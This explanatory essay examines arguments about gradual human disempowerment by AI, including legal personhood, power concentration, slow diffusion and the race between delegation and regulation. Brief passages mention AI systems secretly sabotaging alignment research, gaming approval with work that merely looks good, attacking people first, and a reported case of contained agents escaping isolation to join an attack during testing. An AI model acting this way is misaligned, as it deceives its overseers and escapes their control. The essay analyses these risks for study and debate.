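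They also want to give AI systems a reason to obey the law. If a Wal-Mart employee commits murder, the law punishes the employee and not only the company, because Wal-Mart cannot watch everyone all the time. Owners cannot watch everything their AI systems do either. An AI needs money and compute to achieve its goals, and an A-corp that broke the law could lose both, so even an AI that did not care about the law would have a reason to follow it.

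Ohio's bill would rule out A-corps, since it forbids AI managers. Utah's law might allow them, because the legal person would be the company.

Arbel and his colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They accept that successful A-corps would accumulate resources, and that AI systems might come to control much of the economy. They reply that AI will become more important to the economy anyway, and that without A-corps the profits may well go to a few companies that develop and own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, or let A-corps grow only if they had proved trustworthy.

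Registration would make these policies easier to carry out, since a government can't tax or limit a business it can't find. But the policies also require governments that still respond to voters, which is part of what proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument doubt.

The paper also describes a way for wealth to leave human control with the owner's consent. An owner could withdraw all of an A-corp's assets and close it. But if the company was doing well, she might prefer to pay its AI systems a salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. This could be one of the small leaks that Millidge worries about, and it would matter most if the AI systems invested their salaries and earned more than people did.

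### Salib and Goldstein on AI rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein argue that giving some rights directly to AI systems, mainly the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, would make people safer. They are concerned about open conflict between people and misaligned AI. An AI that people can switch off at any time has little to lose by attacking first, and people who know this have a reason to act before it does.

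Legal rights could help keep the peace between people and AIs by letting them trade, as an example with invented payoffs illustrates. Suppose that people and an AI each get 2 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. Now suppose that rights allow the two sides to trade, which raises the value of peace to 4 each. An AI that expects people to keep the peace gets 4 by doing the same and only 3 by attacking. If it expects an attack, it still does better to attack, so trade helps only if the two sides also trust each other.

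*How to Count AIs* makes a similar argument for A-corps. AI systems that can build up assets lawfully have less to gain from going rogue, and other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop any that went rogue.

These arguments are about violent takeover and don't easily apply to gradual disempowerment. AI systems with property rights could save, reinvest and peacefully come to own most of the economy. Trade would also keep the peace only while people had something useful to offer AI systems. If human work made up 1% of output, as in one of Restrepo's examples, AI systems might lose little by ending the trade. A skeptic also can't combine these arguments with the claim that AI will be unable to own anything, because they depend on AI having property rights.

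### Using the right to intervene

Denying AI legal personhood gives people valuable control over AI and legal recourse. If a company's AI owned the factory, the director might have to win a lawsuit before she could replace the AI. Under current law, she can replace it at any time, and anyone it harms can sue the company.

But a human owner would need to know when to dismiss her AI. Arbel and his colleagues argue that people often can't practically monitor every decision their AI agents make, because watching them that closely would cancel the benefit of using them. General laws against AI personhood also don't reserve any decisions for people, unlike rules that require human review in medicine, justice or war.

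She would also have to be willing to put the company at a disadvantage. After years of approving proposals, she may not know why the company uses its current suppliers or how it sets its prices. If she dismissed the AI, she would have to relearn the business while her rivals went on using theirs. The law would let her dismiss it, but her shareholders might then replace her with a director who would use one.

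## Whether the risk is really power concentration among a few people

Davidson thinks that in many stories of gradual disempowerment, most people lose influence but a few keep it or gain more. If shareholders replace a director because she dismissed her AI, for example, people still hold power over the company. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that these stories are about either misalignment or power concentration. If the AI systems are misaligned, the risk is one people already worry about. If the systems do what the people in charge want, those people stay in charge, and power is concentrated in their hands.

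Davidson accepts that everyone could lose influence even if developers solved alignment, but he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He did not calculate the ratio. He spent a couple of days on the question and calls his notes very rough.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, is more worried. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he argued that civilization could head towards outcomes nobody wants even if AI systems were aligned with particular people or groups. He put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. His estimate covers disaster by any route, while Davidson compares one route with others, so both could be right.

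### Why the people at the top might keep control

Davidson asks how, concretely, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose their power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and he thinks dozens of people control them. These people want to stay in control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose it. They could then agree to stop whatever threatened them all. If they couldn't agree, he imagines a leader might sit in a bunker while AI delegates competed economically or militarily, and later take charge of whatever the delegates had won.

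He also denies that handing decisions to AI is a loss in itself. Human leaders are often selfish and incompetent, and he compares keeping them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If an aligned AI is better at getting people what they want, delegating decisions to it could give them more control over events.

The hypothesis is most distinctive if AI systems are slightly misaligned, serving people badly but never trying to seize power. Davidson doubts that this state would last. People could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment for years, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a human. Systems aligned enough to make progress would help build better-aligned ones, which would make more progress. If the systems secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be power-seeking AI rather than gradual disempowerment. They might instead produce work that merely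 looked good enough to earn approval, but he thinks people would probably notice.

His claim that leaders could cooperate rests on what game theorists call an iterated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two leaders each get 3 a year if both hold back from risky delegation and 1 a year if both race ahead. If only one races, that leader gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single year, each does better by racing. But if racing once means that the other side races every year afterwards, a leader has to choose between 3 every year and a single 5 followed by 1 every year. Let *d* be the weight a leader gives to next year compared with this year. Holding back pays if

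3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*)

which is true if *d* is at least 0.5. Even fairly impatient leaders could therefore keep to the agreement.

The result depends on how soon leaders can detect cheating. If a leader could race for ten years before the other side noticed, *d* would have to be at least 0.93. If racing first brought a permanent lead worth 5 every year, no amount of patience would be enough. So Davidson's argument holds only if leaders care about the distant future, can check on one another, and can't win outright by moving first.

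A commenter on the essay who had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* questioned whether leaders would be patient. Some might accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI do as it pleases with everything they own. Each leader who took such a deal would put pressure on the others, who need power now to have any later. The commenter added that leaders might also fail to agree on how to split the gains from cooperating.

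Davidson replied that this leader could hand over to an AI that represented his interests, so the story must involve misalignment. The commenter disagreed, because the leader had knowingly traded the future for the present. The commenter also expected safer AI to perform much worse, in which case competition could push leaders to use misaligned systems even if someone knew how to build aligned ones. That would put the danger on the misalignment side of Davidson's dilemma, but a technical solution to alignment would not remove it.

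### Whom an institution's AI would serve

Kulveit replies that the dilemma depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, he thinks aligned AI could still leave no one in charge. He would accept the dilemma only if "aligned" meant something far more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson said he disagreed with Kulveit even on the modest meaning.

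Kulveit also rejects the idea that dozens of people would control states and large companies. The person nominally in charge often serves the organization more than they control it, and he expects AI systems in institutions to serve the institution too. Suppose a minister orders her department's AI to stop a payment that the law requires. An AI that serves the department will refuse, as a good civil servant would. If such systems filled every post, the department could run by its own rules no matter who was minister.

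Kulveit replies to Davidson with a dilemma. If the US government's AI systems serve the government as a whole, officials will end up rubber-stamping what the systems do. If the systems serve a particular person, such as the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would fight.

Davidson asked in reply why the officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI serving the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. It might well do so, but a duty to protect people doesn't determine how much military strength or economic growth a country should give up for their sake, and a government under pressure from rivals could interpret that duty very narrowly.

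80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that a head of state could stage a coup with military AI trained to be loyal to him instead of to the law, and it recommends training AI to follow the law. Law-abiding AI would obstruct a would-be dictator, but it would also resemble the AI that Kulveit expects to outlast the influence of the officials it works for. People's control would then depend on whether they could still change the law and whether the AI would obey the new law.

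### What happened to the kings

Kulveit also compares political leaders to the British king, in whose name officials still collect taxes. Leaders could keep their offices but lose their power. Duvenaud likewise told Wiblin that people could become a "useless head of state" in a machine economy they don't understand, with no guarantee that anyone would respect their property. He admitted that he has no conclusive account of how they would lose even a small permanent income.

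The commenter who objected that British kings lost their power through war and revolution also gave a second cause, closer to gradual disempowerment. Most people were commoners, so most of the best writers were too, and some kings and aristocrats came to believe what they read. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire even though he attacked people like them. AI systems that wrote most of what people read might similarly persuade them to give up power. But the court had no equally witty writer on its side, whereas with AI, even a group that paid for only 1% of what people read might produce work as engaging as the other 99%.

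Another commenter doubted that medieval kings had much power to lose. They depended on wealthy nobles, who tolerated a king because they needed somebody to settle their disputes.

The analogy does little to show how power could pass from people to machines. Kings lost power to nobles, parliaments and voters, who wanted it and could withhold taxes or fight for it. An AI that doesn't seek power has no such motive, so power would have to shift to it for some other reason, such as competition between leaders. The British case also ended with other people in charge, as Davidson would predict.

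### Davidson's case against himself

To test his view, Davidson tries to describe a world in which everyone loses influence even though no AI seeks power. This world has about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of smaller firms that adapt those companies' models, and several rival blocs, including the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East. The AI systems are slightly misaligned, but anyone who refuses to use them falls behind.

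People then adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing. They say they don't care what happens in twenty years, or that AI systems have rights, or that AI is humanity's worthy successor. They treat warnings as attacks on their status. Those who still want to keep control tend to use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

In this world, each company can have a good reason to do something that leaves people as a group worse off. Suppose the leaders of each of the 20 companies direct 5 units of resources, for a total of 100. When a company gives its AI systems more autonomy, it gains 3 units and each of the others loses 0.2. If only one company does this, its leaders end up with 8 units. If all 20 do it, each company gains 3 units but loses 3.8, so its leaders end up with 4.2. People then direct only 84 units in total, and the other 16 go to whatever the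 AI systems pursue.

The leaders may see this and still fail to stop it. Hundreds of people would have to agree, and 20 companies form 190 pairs, each of which would need a reason to trust each other. Countries might refuse to deal with enemies whose ideas they despise. One country's AI could not confirm that another's would keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data. The second country would not give that access to an AI it hadn't verified. The leaders would also have little selfish reason to hurry, since they would not expect to die.

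Davidson calls this scenario coherent but unlikely. He expects fewer people to hold power, which would make it easier for them to agree. He also thinks cultures often change radically because older generations die off, which he doesn't expect to happen here. A commenter replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch, and that proponents expect nearly everyone to lose influence in the same way.

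Davidson then tries to tell the disempowerment story with alignment solved. Companies might stop offering truthful AI because it made them look bad, and come to believe their own excuses for doing so. The few people who insisted on truthful AI might own less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose every vote. He finds this more convincing than he expected, but thinks AI would have to be truthful wherever customers could check it, and that this truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. He also thinks employees would want truthful AI for themselves.

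His reassurance about humanity as a whole depends partly on only a few people having power. Ten leaders can reach an agreement more easily than hundreds can, so humanity is less likely to lose control altogether if only ten hold power. But almost everyone would already have lost their influence to those ten.

### Three meanings of "humanity is disempowered"

People disagree partly because they mean different things by the disempowerment of humanity. They may mean that every person has lost meaningful influence, that most people have, or that people collectively have, so that they could not change the course of events even by acting together.

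Suppose first that 10,000 people, about one in every 800,000 alive, own almost all the world's AI and actually rule. They argue with one another, make decisions, and can change their minds, and their AI systems carry out what they decide. Everyone else lives comfortably but has no say.

Suppose an elected cabinet signs whatever laws its AI systems draft. A minister can still change details, such as the route of a railway. But if the cabinet rejected the main policies, the country would fall behind its rivals, and voters would soon elect a cabinet that accepted them. Other countries are in the same position, and they cannot agree to stop.

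| Who has lost influence? | 10,000 owners who rule | A cabinet that signs |
|---|---|---|
| Every person | No | Not entirely, since ministers can change details |
| Most people | Yes | Yes |
| People collectively | No, because the owners can change course | Yes |

Davidson thinks the world is much more likely to resemble the first case than the second. Kulveit and his co-authors worry mainly about the second, in which ministers hold office and have some influence but cannot set the country's direction. The two cases are equally bad for someone who only wants a say in how her country works.

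An observer might find it hard to tell whether the owners of AI systems still hold power or have lost it to those systems. A cabinet that signed every draft because it liked them all would have delegated its work without losing power. Ministers could test this by rejecting an important policy and seeing whether the rejection lasted. Owners who still held power could also lose it if they or their heirs got used to approving what their systems proposed.

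### The intelligence curse

A few people could end up with nearly all the power even if none of them planned it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) starts from the same loss of implicit alignment that worries Kulveit. Once AI does the work, states and companies no longer get a return from educating and employing people, so they spend their money on AI instead. People who have lost their wages find it harder to make demands, and influence passes to those who already control AI, capital and natural resources.

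The term "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse" of some oil-rich states, whose rulers can neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and AI could replace them too.

The argument also casts doubt on the idea that demand for human company will protect people. Parents may well want human teachers, but a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If most revenue came from AI companies, governments would depend much less on ordinary taxpayers.

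Drago and Laine expect companies to freeze junior hiring first and then automate up the hierarchy until only top executives remain. Wealth would also become more useful, since an investor could run as many copies of a brilliant AI researcher as she had chips for. People without money would have no comparable way to rise. Drago and Laine imagine someone being powerful because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. In their best case, the world resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, with a good life for everyone but little social mobility. Their worse cases include a permanent aristocracy and human extinction.

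Davidson agrees that gradual disempowerment differs from a deliberate power grab, since elites would only need to let competition continue. He worries more about AI-enabled coups, which he thinks would concentrate power further.

The argument is weakest where it moves from people losing economic value to people losing political influence. Voters can still remove a government that doesn't need their labour, and they could demand a share of what AI produces. Drago and Laine reply that a country which taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind its rivals. Whether it did would depend on how large the tax was and whether other countries imposed one too.

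The curse may not leave a few people in charge either. In the last stage of automation that Drago and Laine describe, a company's board replaces even its top executives with AI. They call this their most speculative claim and think that taste, long-term planning and local knowledge could keep human executives useful for years. But the pressure that pushes out workers could eventually push out the people who gained from replacing them, as Kulveit expects.

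### What changes in practice

If Davidson is right, the risk should be called power concentration, but most people still face it. 80,000 Hours describes this kind of power concentration as "the political disempowerment of almost all humans". People outside the ruling group might be rich, but only as long as the rulers allowed it. They would have no valuable work to withhold and little chance of winning an uprising. AI systems could also go on enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death.

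The main practical difference is that solving alignment would be far from enough. A LessWrong essay also called *Extreme power concentration* warns that AI that reliably obeyed its operators could make states more stable and totalitarian than any in history. Large projects have so far needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. An aligned AI workforce could let a few people do as much without needing anyone else's cooperation.

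Preventing power concentration would therefore require watching both AI systems and the people who control them. 80,000 Hours proposes checking models for secret loyalties, protecting whistleblowers, and giving legislatures and auditors access to the most capable AI. It also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States. Drago and Laine want AI that makes ordinary people more productive and that individuals can eventually control for themselves.

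Some of these measures conflict with attempts to keep humanity as a whole in control. A single AI developer could be careful because it would have no competitors to race against, but its leaders would have enormous power. Sharing AI among many companies and countries would limit that power but bring the world closer to Davidson's scenario, where too many parties have to agree. Government oversight can also stop a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so.

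The skeptic's argument also changes what people should work on first. Davidson suggests leaving gradual disempowerment until later, because people will understand it better once it begins. He doesn't suggest waiting to work on coups carried out with AI, because people might recognize one too late to stop it.

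## The view of AI as a normal technology

Davidson's advice to leave gradual disempowerment until later is safer if AI takes a long time to change how people work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to take decades, a case they made in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and have extended since. They consider AI a major technology, like electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that it will spread through society much as those technologies did, and that it is a tool people can and should keep under control.

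### Four stages

A better AI model changes the economy only after somebody turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and organizations rearrange their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the four stages invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, and argue that each has its own speed limit. The examples in the table come mostly from Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides and his July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he calls the last stage adaptation.

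| Stage | Electricity | AI in software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Discovering the principles of electromagnetism | Large language models | Scarce hardware and money; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Electrical appliances | Coding agents | Knowledge that nobody has written down; the cost of errors in real-world trials |
| Adoption | Putting an electric generator where the steam engine stood | Individuals making simple apps | The time people need to change their habits |
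| Diffusion | Rebuilding factories around the production line | Perhaps software made to order for each team | Reorganizing firms, retraining workers, changing laws |

Factory owners gained little at first from swapping steam for electricity. The gains came once they realized that electricity could carry power to any part of the building, so they could lay out the factory in the order of the work. This took about 40 years and also required new ways of hiring and training workers. Narayanan thinks companies that hope to drop an AI agent into an employee's place are repeating the owners' first mistake. He says this kind of reorganization has barely started for AI, even in software engineering.

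Products can also take much longer to develop than the methods behind them. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, which in turn improved the driving. But this took more than two decades, because developers could expand each round of trials only as far as safety allowed.

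Even a capable AI agent may be too unreliable for a firm to leave unsupervised. If an agent succeeds at 70% of tasks, and they are always the same ones, a firm can give it those tasks without checking its work, but if it might fail at any task, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

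In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, denies that advanced AI would spread slowly or that strict speed limits exist. The factory example suggests one way the limits could fail. Old factories were slow to change because their belts, gears and workers were arranged around a steam engine. A company staffed by AI from its first day would have nothing to rearrange, though it would still need customers, permits and reliable AI.

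### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People today can alter the planet's climate because they have knowledge and tools that their distant ancestors lacked, although their brains are much the same. They see AI as another such tool, so better AI also makes the people who use it more capable. The important question, in their view, is whether AI acting alone can outdo people working with AI.

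AI can far outperform people at chess, where speed matters so much that a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like this. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never pushed humans to become the best possible forecasters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they were comparing AI with trained teams who have good tools, and that the abilities of such teams don't depend mainly on biology.

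Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as a two-step process in which a capable AI gains power and then acts against people. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly try to prevent the second step by aligning the AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first by limiting what AI systems can reach and do. Their approach is therefore relevant to gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over power to systems that may never turn against anyone.

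"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that market forces will do much to limit the use of poorly controlled AI, because it makes too many mistakes to be good business, and calls for regulation to do the rest. Its main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, which was notorious for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit.

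But "AI as Normal Technology" also describes social media as an industry where this did not work. People can usually trace a crash to the car that caused it, but researchers still dispute what harm social media has done, and regulators have been slow to act. Gradual disempowerment would be more like social media. If a company's AI orders bad steel, customers complain and the company fixes it. But if the AI makes such good choices that nobody at the company could any longer run it without the system, customers have nothing to complain about, and the company is under no market pressure to reduce its dependence.

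### Work as supervision

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI: specifying what it should do, monitoring it and stepping in when it fails. They point out that most jobs before the Industrial Revolution involved manual labour, while many factory workers now program robots, watch assembly lines and respond to breakdowns. Narayanan compares the future office worker to a crane operator, who decides where the load goes while the machine lifts it.

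He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and answering for the result. Writing code was only about a third of the work, he estimates. Suppose AI makes that third 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else. A project that took 100 hours now takes

67 + 33 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 79 hours

so the same engineers finish about 27% more projects. If the coding took no time at all, they would still finish only 50% more.

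The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, to 2.8 times the old level, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The close agreement is partly luck, because activity isn't the same as speed and 180% is the largest effect they found. Still, the results suggest that something other than writing code now limits how much software people release. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes one from June 2026 titled "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't". That prediction depends on AI remaining much worse at the other two thirds of the job.

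"AI as Normal Technology" argues against having a person approve every AI decision. It predicts that such a person would either become "a rubber stamp" or lose out to a less careful competitor, which is close to what proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument fear. The paper favors looser controls. At Hammer Co., software could stop the AI from spending above a limit, auditors could check a sample of its contracts, and managers could have a week to cancel any of them. The director would then review only the few proposals that mattered, instead of having 72 seconds for each of 400.

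This would improve supervision, but it might not employ many people. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of promising methods includes AI judges that check whether another system's proposed actions are safe, and simpler AI systems that oversee more capable ones. Narayanan replies that evaluation is hard to automate because it requires judgment, and that every new capability creates more to evaluate, so human supervisors will have plenty of work if he is right.

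Auditors may have less leverage than crane operators, though. A crane stops when its operator strikes, but an AI can keep working without an audit unless the law or the software forces it to stop.

### How fast firms are adopting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that popular statistics often measure how many people have tried AI, not how much they use it. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

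More recently, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, by the US Census Bureau's measure. At that pace, six percentage points a year, it would take another 13 years for every firm to use it. The measure counts a firm that uses AI for a few emails the same as one that has automated most of its work, so it gives little indication of how much human work AI has replaced.

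McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, meaning that they were extending them beyond a trial, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect profits to lag behind adoption in companies that have not yet reorganized.

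AI companies are adopting AI much faster. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading here means doing the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Its staff also have more skill at delegating to AI, and more reason to do it, than almost anyone. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025–2026 had agents writing and editing entire files.

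*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a less favorable outside test, in which agents were given research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The two findings are compatible, because an AI could lead a lot of well-defined work at Anthropic and still fail at open-ended research.

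Anthropic's figure is some evidence against the claim that reorganization takes decades, but it comes from a single company that is adopting its own product. If insurers or manufacturers reported a similar jump, the evidence would be much stronger, and the last stage might be slow only for firms that start late.

### Where the two camps agree

*AI 2027*, published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence within a few years. *Lab vs. Life*, which compares the two, points out that superintelligence in *AI 2027* develops in relative isolation in a laboratory, while in the normal-technology view progress depends on repeated contact with real users.

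In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by authors from both sides. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that people whose tasks are automated will probably find other tasks. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within the next decade.

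They disagree about whether that will happen. *AI 2027* presents it as more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a laboratory can build strong AGI, because the system would have to learn from the real world at the world's pace. They accept that AI could automate most mental work in the long run, but they expect people to outperform it in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Both sides also oppose letting current AI control critical systems, including technology companies and government decision-making, but for different reasons. The *AI 2027* side might accept such a handover once someone had rigorously shown the AI to be aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan said in his 2026 talk that a world where AI owns and runs companies is "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democracy. On this point he is closer to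 Kulveit than to Davidson.

### The predictions so far

The joint statement predicted that AI might match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. That prediction is coming true quickly. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was about 0.5% at its release in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup, and 99.9% with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed.

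Another shared prediction was that in early 2029 most people would still have jobs and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The part about jobs is on course, but the part about science already looks doubtful. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that some of the others may contain errors, but if even a modest share of the work is new and correct, it is hard to maintain that AI cannot make discoveries in mathematics.

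Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions have held up best on the economy, where the effects of AI are still gradual despite rapid technical progress. Their prediction about persuasion looks weaker than it did. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results don't strictly refute the prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interest. The original essay had already noted that people often give to charity willingly.

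They also wrote in 2025 that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard. But according to the testing organization METR, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI had strong reasons to contain the agents but failed to.

*AI 2027* has been more accurate about technology than about dates. When it was published, three of its authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the joint statement seven months later, these had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. Its prediction that AI would take over AI research before most other work fits Anthropic's figures. In 2021, one of the three, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a forecast for 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call that forecast's technical predictions eerily accurate, but Kokotajlo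 conceded to them that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

So far, AI capabilities have advanced roughly as one side expected, and the economy has absorbed them roughly as the other side expected. The two sides disagree most about what would happen once AI could do nearly everything, and neither trend tests that.

### What slow diffusion leaves open

Slow diffusion delays the replacement of people but doesn't show that it will stop. If organizations handed over 10% of the roles people still hold each year, people would lose half their roles in about seven years. At 2% a year, that would take about 34 years, and people would lose 87% of their roles within a century. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, grants that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

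Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the process might never finish. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and people move to tasks that are still scarce, including new ones. This helps only if people remain better than AI at enough of the new tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor believe people will for a long time, but they write "We do not know" about what follows the advanced AI they describe. Narayanan also says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself.

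The original essay discusses gradual harms, including inequality, concentration of power, the decline of the free press and the erosion of democracy. It treats these as more important than sudden catastrophe if AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that such harms are unlikely to be existential, but they don't examine whether people could permanently lose influence as their labour became less necessary. They also leave out military AI, where the pressure to delegate decisions to AI may be strongest.

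Narayanan has since described something close to gradual disempowerment in his own profession. He warned researchers against using AI agents as black boxes, which he thinks will lead people to "gradually give up control over time". He also described a dependence spiral, in which people use AI for tasks they have not mastered and lose what little skill they had. If scientists let AI review their papers, he argued, they would give it control over the direction of research. He tries to master a task before using AI for it, and he spends about ten hours a week of the time AI saves him on learning new skills and ways of working. Hammer Co. could ask its managers to do the same, but it would be paying each of them for about ten hours a week that a rival could save.

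The view is most useful to a skeptic because it implies that people will keep much of their leverage over the next few decades. If organizations take that long to rebuild themselves around AI, employers and governments will still need people, who can use their leverage to pass laws on delegation, ownership and taxes. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this to happen by itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 announcement of a new research organization, they and Rishi Bommasani write that existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

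## Delegation and regulation in hospitals, courts, banks and armies

If AI spreads slowly anywhere, it should be where a mistake can kill, imprison or bankrupt someone. Skeptics build a separate argument on this:

1. Where mistakes cost most, the law already makes somebody answer for them. A doctor can lose her licence, and a bank can lose a lawsuit.
2. People who answer for a decision hesitate to hand it to a machine, and their professions resist as well.
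3. AI therefore takes over these decisions slowly, and its first failures come while its share is still small.
4. Lawmakers respond by requiring that a person can overrule the machine.
5. The rules arrive before people lose control, and the people they put in charge use their authority.

Proponents reply that cost and competition can lead institutions to delegate before the rules allow it. A hospital short of money or an army whose enemy reacts faster may not wait for a new law. Proponents also doubt that a required reviewer would check decisions carefully. She may be like the director of Hammer Co., who has 72 seconds for each proposal and approves them all.

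### The race between delegation and rules

Suppose AI makes 2% of the decisions in some field when people first see the need for a rule. If the rule takes *T* years to arrive and AI's share doubles every *D* years, then

share when the rule arrives = 2% × 2^(*T*/*D*)

In the four years a rule takes, the share of decisions made by AI grows to 32% if it doubles every year and to about 5% if it doubles every three years. At 5%, almost everyone in the field still knows how to do the work without AI, but at 32%, the staff needed to return those decisions to people may no longer be there.

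The next table applies the formula to how long some real rules and corrections have taken. The growth rates are invented, and real growth would slow before reaching 100%.

| Rule or correction | Time taken | Share if it doubles yearly | Share if it doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Robodebt, from national launch to halt | 3.3 years (2016–2019) | 20% | 4% |
| Dutch model for checking childcare benefits, from first use to withdrawal | about 7 years (2013–2020) | 100% | 10% |
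| EU AI Act, from proposal to its main high-risk duties | 6.6 years (2021–2027) | 100% | 9% |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, from first meeting to current deadline | 14 years (2014–2028) | 100% | 51% |

Even slow lawmakers have a reasonable chance of acting in time if delegation is slow, except on weapons. If the share of decisions made by AI doubles every year, only the quickest correction in the table comes before AI makes all of them.

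The skeptic's case is strongest where a machine needs permission before it can be sold or used. *T* is zero when the rules exist before the machine does. In America and Europe, for example, a company cannot simply start selling a diagnostic device, because regulators control which devices reach the market.

### How often reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

Most rules on AI decisions rely on a person to check the output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, and researchers have measured it most often in medicine.

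*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, so the experiment shows how doctors respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real product performs.

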